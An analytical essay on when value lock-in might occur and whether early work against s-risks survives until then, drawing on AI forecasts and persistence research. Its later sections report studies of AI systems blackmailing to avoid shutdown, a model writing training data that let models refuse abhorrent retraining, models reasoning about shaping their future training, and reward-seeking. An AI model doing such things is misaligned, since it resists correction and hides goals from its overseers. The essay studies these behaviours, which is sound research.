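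That leaves a much higher prior for an early lock-in. If lock-in will happen within 10,000 years and is equally likely in each century, the prior for the next 100 years is 1 per cent, and a Bayes factor of 100 would raise it to about 50 per cent. If it will happen within 1,000 years, the prior is 10 per cent, and a factor of 9 is enough to raise it to 50 per cent. Whether the arguments about AI are that strong is a matter of judgement, but they no longer have to overcome odds of millions to one. MacAskill's more recent estimates suggest that he takes this century's importance seriously despite a low prior.

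Even a delay of a few centuries matters a great deal for early efforts. If an effort's expected effect halves every 100 years, only an eighth of it would remain after 300 years.

### Early lock-in and eventual lock-in

Similarly, one could argue that values will probably keep changing because they always have. Karnofsky, like Finnveden and colleagues, replies that past change is weak evidence of future change if its causes disappear. He adds two causes that technology could remove. The first is that even powerful governments of the past could see and control little of what happened in their territory. The second is that most of today's governments try to improve people's lives, which requires change. Once there is little left to improve, they might prefer to keep things as they are.

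Karnofsky nonetheless considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks that even without lock-in, this century would offer the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. But if the effects of that transition later faded, shaping it would not help prevent suffering millions of years from now.

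Like Finnveden and colleagues, he thinks the chance of lock-in grows over time, since a society that opposes it can always change its mind later. He adds that digital people who think much faster than humans could have many chances to reconsider within a few calendar years.

In an April 2024 discussion of a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett, a critic of common arguments about AI risk, questioned whether lock-in is likely at some point, and especially whether it is likely soon after human labour becomes obsolete. He thought a strong form was plausible but unlikely, and that some weaker forms were likely. He argued that civilisation has never had much central control over its culture, so cultural and evolutionary forces could push values far from where they started even if every AI were aligned. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety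 researcher, replied that, unlike in the past, the groups in power could be immortal and digital minds would be possible. Barnett doubted that any group would keep the same form and power over a very long time.

Barnett guessed that another century of alignment research before advanced AI would make lock-in slightly more likely. He leaned against aiming for such a delay, partly because he feared that restricting innovation would let society's institutions decay. The delay would also give the effects of present work on s-risks another hundred years to fade.

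## Published estimates of the date and what they assume

Most writers on lock-in argue that it will come early or late without giving a number. The few published estimates measure different things, and some predate current AI systems. Forecasts of human-level AI are more numerous and more recent, but human-level AI is only one of several steps toward lock-in.

### Estimates of lock-in

In August 2025, MacAskill wrote in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that he expected the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. He attributed most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI systems taking control from humanity.

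A fall of a third could happen in very different ways. There might be a one-in-three chance that everything important about the future is decided by 2100, and a two-in-three chance that nothing is. A campaign to protect digital minds would then have a one-in-three chance of reaching lock-in this century. Alternatively, one matter that accounts for a third of the variance, such as which country dominates the world, might be certain to be decided by 2100 while everything else stays open. The campaign's effects could then go on fading after 2100, because the treatment of digital minds would still be undecided.

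Variance also gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, because it squares each outcome's distance from the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 possible futures are worth between 0 and 10, and the last one contains astronomical suffering and is worth −1,000. That single future accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. Someone who sees the future this way could expect the variance to fall by a third only if events this century did much to determine whether the terrible outcome happens.

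*Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, calls lock-in this century reasonably likely and at least as likely as extinction. The comparison with extinction sets only a minimum, which may be low. A reader who puts extinction at 1 per cent could agree with it while giving lock-in the same 1 per cent. MacAskill's May 2026 reply to Hutchinson gives a much higher figure, over 50 per cent, but for an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, which could still leave most of the future open.

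The two sceptical estimates are older. In a Center for Reducing Suffering essay of March 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, Baumann guessed that a steady state has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 1,000 years. He saw no very plausible scenario for an early steady state, and was sceptical of the claim that advanced AI was "around the corner". Tomasik thought values might someday become permanent, "though probably not soon". The most recent works he discusses date from 2018, so his judgement probably also predates current AI. Neither estimate reliably shows what its author believes now. But both men also had reasons that recent AI progress does not refute, such as suspecting that people tend to overrate the importance of their own time.

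Baumann's figure alone leaves the chance of lock-in within the next century largely open. If lock-in is equally likely in every year until it happens, a 50 per cent chance over 1,000 years means about a 7 per cent chance in the first 100. An effort with a half-life of 100 years would then keep about 9 per cent of its expected effect. But the figure is also consistent with a 45 per cent chance of lock-in spread over the next century and almost none in the 900 years after that, in which case the same effort would keep about 32 per cent. Baumann's other remarks suggest that he meant something closer to a constant yearly chance.

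| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | August 2025 | Expected fall in the variance of the future's value this century | About a third |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* | January 2026 | Civilisation enters, or starts heading into, a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, this century | At least as likely as extinction |
| MacAskill | May 2026 | An event by 2100 meaningfully affects long-term value | Over 50% |
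| Baumann | March 2019 | The balance of power between value systems stops changing within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction | Under 50% |
| Tomasik | Probably about 2018 | Civilisation permanently preserves its goals | "Probably not soon" |

All of these could be right at once. Suppose the United States becomes permanently dominant in 2060, but its citizens' values keep changing for 10,000 years. The variance falls in 2060, because the future would have gone differently under another country. The world also enters a state it will not leave, since nobody can displace the United States. But the balance between value systems is still shifting, so civilisation has neither reached Baumann's steady state nor preserved its goals in Tomasik's sense.

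These figures are also the judgements of individual writers or small teams, and none comes from a survey or a forecasting market. Surveys have covered some events that might lead to lock-in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, up from two today. On the same assumption, the median expert sees a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

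Neither number can be used as a forecast of lock-in. An authoritarian government might fall after 20 years, and a civilisation that lost a tenth of its people would still have most of its choices left to make. The first number is still relevant to who might be in power when stable institutions become feasible, and whether those people would want to use those institutions.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

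MacAskill's case for an early date started from forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. In 2025, he cited its users as giving a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Those numbers are now more than a year old, and the site's forecasts have changed a great deal before. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, users in 2023 expected a demanding form of AGI in October 2031, about 25 years sooner than the mid-2057 date they had expected a year earlier. To qualify, a system had to pass as human under expert questioning and have the robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. A copy of the Metaculus page from early 2026, kept by the Longterm Wiki, gives August 2032 for the first general AI system, ten months later than the date forecast in 2023.

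Expert panels expect a later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks.
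2. Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall probability and a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and, by interpolation, roughly 30 per cent by 2045. The 2045 figure is less than half the Metaculus figure for that year, even though the panel's definition doesn't require robotics.

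The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects AI to advance much faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so capable that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without automated ones, even if it could hire the best human researchers in the world. The group's members also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

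| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | First general AI system | August 2032 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

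The panel's recent record suggests that its dates are too late. In the same survey, the institute asked how long a software task the best AI system could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. These short-term errors are a reason to move a forecast for 2050 earlier, though they do not show how wrong it is.

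The AI Futures Project's dates have been unstable too. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that companies would keep even if it meant losing all their human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reported little further change. By November, the group had moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of one report on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

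### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which it began to report how much of its research its own models do. It estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 per cent in February.

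AI could do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress, because it might take over the tasks that matter least. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

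Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a larger change than it sounds:

1. AI capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
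3. Researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more, perhaps a tenfold increase.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, close to Cotra's rough calculation. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues reach similar dates with several methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. This last result deserves less weight because the remaining runs are ones the group had considered unlikely. Before METR's report, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026. The group could not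 establish why the model had been wrong.

The evidence for AGI well before 2045 is nevertheless much stronger than it was when MacAskill cited Metaculus, and far stronger than when Baumann wrote in 2019. A deliberate slowdown could still delay AGI. Lifland and colleagues call for one, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

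### From a forecast of AI to a forecast of lock-in

For someone to lock in their values deliberately in the decades after AGI, four things have to happen. AGI has to arrive, stable institutions have to become feasible, some actor has to be both able and willing to build them, and the attempt has to succeed. The probability of all four is

P(AGI by 2045) × P(feasible within 30 years of AGI) × P(actor able and willing) × P(success)

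where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. MacAskill gives a number only for AGI. He describes the later steps in words, calling it "fairly likely" that extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and "fairly likely" that somebody will then try to exert it. If each phrase means 60 per cent, the two together come to 36 per cent, before any allowance for attempts that fail.

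The numbers below are illustrative, except for the late view's figure for AGI, which comes from the expert panel. The last column shows how far the early view's probability falls if that step alone is changed to the late view's value.

| Step | Early view | Late view | Early view with this step changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2045 | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| Stable institutions feasible within 30 years of AGI | 90% | 50% | 23% |
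| Some actor able and willing | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| The attempt succeeds | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| All four steps | 41% | 0.2% | |

The third step makes the largest difference here because the early view's figure for it is 12 times the late view's, the largest ratio of any step. Anyone who finds 5 per cent too low will get a smaller effect. But there is reason to expect wide disagreement about this step, since it depends on politics and human motives, which no benchmark measures. Better evidence about AI also has a limited effect on the estimate. Someone who holds the late view and becomes certain of AGI by 2045 should raise the probability of lock-in from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, because the other three steps remain as doubtful as before.

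The same is true of the date itself. The table shows the carry-through of an effort that begins in 2026 and has a half-life of 100 years, for two dates of AGI and two intervals between AGI and lock-in.

| | Lock-in 30 years after AGI | Lock-in 300 years after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 | 80% | 12% |
| AGI in 2050 | 69% | 11% |

The AI Futures Project and the expert panel differ by about two decades on when AGI will arrive, which changes carry-through by at most 11 percentage points. The length of the gap between AGI and lock-in changes it by nearly 60 points or more. The date of AGI matters proportionally more for efforts that fade quickly. With a half-life of 10 years and a 30-year gap, carry-through is 11 per cent if AGI arrives in 2028 and 2 per cent if it arrives in 2050. With a 300-year gap, practically nothing survives in either case. All these figures count calendar years, so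 they are too high if AI greatly speeds up change in the years before lock-in.

Recent events provide only indirect evidence about whether any actor will be able and willing to lock in values. METR's estimate is higher for Anthropic alone than when other companies' models are included, which may mean that a leading company can pull ahead of its rivals as AI takes over research. But Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method, which would make it harder for one country to dominate. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. This shows that a government will restrict foreigners' access to powerful AI, but not that it wants to fix anyone's values for millions of years.

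The four steps also leave out several routes to lock-in, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum. AGI might arrive after 2045 and still lead to lock-in this century. Rival groups might divide up the star systems and keep what they hold without anyone intending the division to be permanent. A misaligned AI might take control, and then the third step would no longer depend on whether any human wants lock-in. People who think such a takeover is likely have much more reason to treat the date of AGI as a rough date for the point of no return. If humans stay in charge, the date of lock-in depends far more on what the most powerful governments and companies choose to do once AGI exists.

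## Whether influence exerted beforehand reaches the moment of lock-in

An early lock-in helps an early effort only if some of the effort's effect survives until the point of no return and affects what becomes fixed then. A norm against cruelty to digital minds might be as strong in 2050 as in 2030 and still change nothing if the lock-in in 2050 fixes the goal of a military AI system whose designers ignored public opinion. An early effort could influence a lock-in through the people in charge at the time, the documents and laws they inherit, or the AI models themselves, if the values that developers train into today's models pass to later ones. History provides evidence about people and laws, and recent experiments provide some about models. Nobody has observed a lock-in of values, so none of this evidence measures whether influence persists through one.

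### Effects that have lasted for centuries

Economists usually look for lasting effects by comparing places that a past event affected with similar places that it spared. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of the boundary of a forced labour system. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers made villages inside the boundary, in parts of Peru and Bolivia, send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, while villages outside it sent nobody. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less than those outside, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

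Attitudes may last even longer. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed their Jewish neighbours for the plague and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, found that these towns were about six times as likely to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s as towns without a medieval massacre, and that they gave the Nazi Party more votes. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. If contact with outsiders weakens old attitudes, slow-changing towns are a poor guide to how long a norm would last while AI was transforming society.

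*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, 2011) combines surveys of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries with records of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. People whose ancestors' group had suffered heavy raids trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. Nunn and Wantchekon attribute most of this to norms and beliefs that families pass on, and less to the institutions of the places where people now live.

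Morgan Kelly argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to have similar climates, wealth and religions. The usual significance tests treat every town as a separate piece of evidence, but 300 towns in ten clusters of similar towns may provide little more information than ten towns. Kelly generated maps of random numbers in which nearby points had similar values, and found that one map often appeared to "explain" another, at significance levels that were wrong by several orders of magnitude. He then took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with this kind of noise. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern data better than the real history did.

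This criticism shows that researchers could have found many of their lasting effects even if the effects did not exist. The true number may therefore be much smaller than the literature suggests, though this does not mean that past influences fade.

### Why most effects might still shrink fast

In Thorstad's view, long-term effects become improbable much faster than they become large. He calls this rapid diminution, and he cites Kelly as one reason to distrust apparent exceptions to it. If an effect ten times as large is also ten times less likely, effects of every size add the same amount to the expected value, and enormous effects matter as much as small ones. If it is a hundred times less likely, each size adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and effects beyond the first few sizes can be ignored. Thorstad thinks most actions resemble the second case.

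His evidence is that persistence studies have found few large and lasting effects, but he accepts that the field's methods may prevent researchers from examining some types of effect. The bombing studies he relies on measured things that are easier to count than moral beliefs.

A bombed city also tends to recover because people still have reasons to live there. Whether society similarly returns to its old practices after a moral reform depends on whether anyone still gains from undoing the reform. An animal welfare law that raises farmers' costs gives them a reason to lobby against it every year, but farmers who come to believe that animals matter may not want it repealed.

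Thorstad also sets a higher bar than the reply from early lock-in has to meet. He asks whether an action's long-run effects are larger than its short-run effects, but someone who expects lock-in by 2056 only needs an effect to last 30 years. The studies by Dell, by Voigtländer and Voth, and by Nunn and Wantchekon all describe effects that, if real, lasted far longer.

A more serious problem with using these studies to support early efforts is that the lasting effects seem to have been unintended. The officials who sent Peruvian villagers to the mines wanted silver, and the people who ran the slave trade had no plan to make Africans distrust their neighbours. The Catholic Church, another of Thorstad's examples, may have changed the psychology of Western Europeans, probably without meaning to. Even if many past actions had lasting effects, people trying to produce a particular effect could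 still have little reason for hope. Thorstad also mentions the Roman sack of Carthage, which helped to secure Rome's empire and changed the course of Western civilisation, although it is still hard to say whether for better or worse.

### The American founders

The founders of the United States set out to make certain liberal values last. MacAskill suggests that these values, which have survived "in modified but recognisable form", might yet become permanent through AI-enforced institutions.

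Selection bias weakens this example as evidence of what early efforts can achieve. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected the world's national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found that the typical one lasts only about 20 years. With a half-life of 20 years, a constitution would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years and about a one-in-3,700 chance of lasting as long as the American one has. The real odds were better, because some constitutions are clearly sturdier than others, but someone drafting a constitution today cannot assume that it will be one of those.

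The founders also failed to preserve some of what they wrote. Their constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required people in free states to return slaves who had escaped. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865, after a civil war. The founders' views survived only where later Americans wanted to keep them, and the founders could not have known which views those would be.

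The survival of a value also doesn't show that the people who wrote it down had a lasting effect. Canadians and Australians have freedoms similar to those of Americans, without having had the same founders. If Americans would have ended up with roughly the same freedoms anyway, the American founders have had much less lasting influence than the survival of their values suggests.

If the United States does build AI systems to enforce its constitution, though, the engineers and officials of the time will have to decide how those systems interpret phrases such as "due process". MacAskill's comparison with summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton applies to a group that can store a model of its own founders' judgement, which nobody did for Madison. Much of what becomes fixed will therefore be the engineers' and officials' reading of an 18th-century text.

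### Whether abolition was bound to happen

The abolition of slavery is a better comparison for people who want to reduce s-risks, because it extended moral concern to victims whom the powerful had ignored. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks whether abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. If every industrial society would have abolished slavery sooner or later, the abolitionists affected only when it happened.

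Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of its empire. Slave plantations were still profitable, and Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. This makes abolition hard to explain by economic interest alone. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), traces the British campaign to particular circumstances, including the loss of the American colonies, which made many Britons anxious about their country's moral standing. In his view, the campaign could easily have failed to form.

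On the other side, almost every country abolished slavery within the next century and a half, under very different governments. But the countries did not decide independently, which weakens this as evidence that abolition was inevitable. British diplomats pressed other governments to sign treaties against the slave trade, and British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian waters shortly before Brazil banned the trade in 1850. Counting Brazil and Britain as separate cases repeats the mistake that Kelly found in persistence studies. Since worldwide abolition has happened only once, the question probably has no firm answer.

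The record on durability is mixed too. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. In the 20th century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in camps. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, although no country now permits people to own slaves. The legal norm against slavery has survived far better than people in 1802 might have expected, but it has repeatedly been evaded.

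Contingency matters less if lock-in comes early. Suppose a campaign brings forward the legal protection of digital minds from 2090 to 2040. If the treatment of digital minds becomes fixed in 2100, the campaign makes no lasting difference, since the protection would have existed by then anyway. If it becomes fixed in 2060, the campaign may determine whether protection lasts for millions of years. If it becomes fixed in 2035, the campaign is too late. Speeding up a reform that everyone would eventually adopt can therefore be worthwhile if lock-in happens between the two adoption dates. However, many early efforts take decades to succeed, so an early lock-in can happen before they do.

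### Through the people in charge

If lock-in comes within 30 years, many of the people who will shape it are already adults. A researcher who is 30 in 2026 will be 60 in 2056, so influence on that person's values would not have to pass to another generation. But the researcher would also have to be in a position to make decisions that affect lock-in.

OpenAI's recent history shows how that can fail. According to Thorstad, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, put at least $30 million and many hours of work into the company in the hope of making the AI industry more careful. Longtermists came to think that OpenAI was not a strong advocate for safety, and they lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. Thorstad uses the case to show how hard it is for even wealthy donors to change a large industry, and adds that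 their money may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous AI. This is a single case, and a public failure is easier to notice than an employee who quietly persuades colleagues, but the donors' formal influence lasted less than a decade.

The way people gain power may also filter out the values that s-risk campaigners care about. MacAskill expects that a global dictator would be more likely than the average person to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to do something like torture enemies for entertainment. If so, most people could come to care about suffering while the one person whose values become locked in does not. Voigtländer and Voth's study of German towns shows how long ordinary people can hold on to an attitude, which is weak evidence about what kind of person will rule them.

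### Through documents and laws

A written rule can outlast its writers, but their successors can change it. AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and often revise them. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

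A rewrite can keep what earlier authors wanted, and a broad value such as minimising harm is probably more likely to survive one than a detailed rule is. But the risk of loss accumulates over repeated rewrites. With one major revision every two and a half years, a clause would go through 12 revisions in 30 years. If it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each revision, it would have a 54 per cent chance of surviving all 12. If it had an 80 per cent chance each time, its overall chance would be 7 per cent.

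These documents can affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents that discussed a written specification, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with different specifications could end up with different values even if their later training was identical. So a person who gets a principle into such a document may change what a model goes on to value, but whoever edits the document before the next model can change that model's values too. The influence lasts as long as the company keeps the wording and continues to train on it.

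### Through the models themselves

For a value to reach lock-in through AI models, it has to hold in situations that developers did not train the model for, survive later training of the same model, and pass to the models that replace it. Researchers have tested the first two steps but have hardly begun to test the third.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In these tests, a model received a goal and an unethical way of pursuing it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much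 data it fell to about 1 per cent.

The researchers got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much data, using examples that looked quite different. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never practised resisting temptation itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

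The good behaviour seemed to depend partly on the model playing a character called Claude. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a different name. After training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. A value that depends on a name might not survive a change of role or branding, and is even less likely to survive a change of government.

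To test whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small model, some of them on documents about the constitution, and then put them all through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, as the earlier training had encouraged, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would survive training that pushed against it.

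*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2026, describes a harder test. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, the second on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

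Afterward, the versions still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On realistic conversations and tasks, the version that had read about good behaviour did no better overall than the version that had read about bad behaviour. It scored lower on one benchmark, designed to measure concern for human well-being. The researchers could not explain this, though they suggested that reading about failures might make a model quicker to learn better habits later.

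The two companies used different documents and different models, so their results do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI's design more closely matches the washing-out objection, which concerns later events whose causes have nothing to do with what earlier people wanted. In OpenAI's setting, most of the effect disappeared within a single model's training.

Other recent work also suggests success depends heavily on the details. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research at the same company as Kutasov and colleagues, so this is probably a fair picture of how often such training disappoints when nobody has spent months looking for the version that works. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani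 and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour more widely. They succeeded with one open model but got much weaker results with others.

### From one model to the next

None of these experiments tested whether a value passes from a model to its successor. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model released since Claude Opus 4.5. A good trait can therefore appear in one Claude model after another because the company trains it in each time. In that case the trait persists because of the company's staff and documents. If a new owner stopped the training, these experiments give no reason to think the next model would inherit the trait from the last.

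Existing models also influence the next generation more directly, by writing much of the material that developers use to train it. In the advice experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the dilemmas and then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests instead of about 1 per cent. The existing model's judgement therefore strongly affected what the new model learned, although a document written by humans guided that judgement.

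A model might also add something nobody asked for. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train another model to accept correction by humans even in extreme cases. The instructions Claude wrote for generating them included an exception that let a model refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The model trained on these documents never consented to objectionable retraining. This is one user's anecdote, and he presents it as such. But if AI does a growing share of AI research, small additions like this could spread a model's values without anyone choosing to pass them on.

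Training also favours some traits over others, whatever developers intend. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if the amount of training stays the same, making it more varied will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking whatever earns reward.

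For example, suppose a model has 1,000 practice sessions. If they are split evenly among ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task can earn reward in 100 sessions. If they cover 1,000 tasks, such a trick can earn reward in only one session, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all 1,000. Training would favor a concern for suffering if developers rewarded it across many tasks, but would tend to weaken it if it earned no reward and sometimes got in the way of finishing a task. Developers are quickly adding varied training tasks, mostly to make models more capable, so the pressure on values they do not deliberately reward may increase.

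A model might resist the pressure if it could anticipate it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report an early sign of this in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. While reviewing ordinary behavioural tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training data and so affect how later models behaved, although the tests did not mention training or future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

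Reasoning of this kind could let values survive from one round of training to the next without anyone's help. A model could behave in whatever way it expected would leave its goals unchanged. Researchers worry that a misaligned model might do this to hide its goals until training is over. Højmark and Newman did not show that GLM-5.3's choices changed any later model. Although GLM-5.3 seemed in their examples to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad ones. A model with a mistaken view of which digital minds can suffer could carry that mistake forward too, and the people trying to correct it might not be able to tell that their training had failed.

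## Which suffering-reduction work depends on the date

The date of lock-in affects which projects are worth attempting. A new method for training AI models may be obsolete within a few years, while a change in public morals may take decades to achieve but can last for generations. DiGiovanni describes two strategies for reducing s-risks when the future is so uncertain. One is to steer the world away from persistent states that are especially prone to large-scale suffering. The other is to put later generations in a better position to reduce s-risks, since they will know more about the dangers.

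Steering requires a persistent state to be close enough that people today can affect which one the world enters. Equipping later people requires that they still have time to act before lock-in and still want to prevent suffering. Steering also requires knowing which states are dangerous, and equipping others requires knowing that the help will not end up increasing suffering.

### Shaping the first powerful AI systems

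An AI system might cause suffering deliberately for several reasons. Training might favour spite or vengefulness, as evolution seems to have done in some humans. Rival AI systems might carry out threats against each other even if causing suffering is not a goal in itself for either. Developers might also almost succeed in training an AI to reduce suffering, but mistakenly reverse the goal so that it increases suffering. DiGiovanni cites a harmless case of such a reversal at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

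Some researchers are looking for ways to prevent conflicts of this kind. Two AI systems can fail to reach a deal because they have different but reasonable ideas of fairness. For example, one might insist on an equal split while the other wants to divide the gains by contribution. One idea for dealing with threats is to give an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra thing to care about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten that instead. If the threat is then carried out, it does little real damage.

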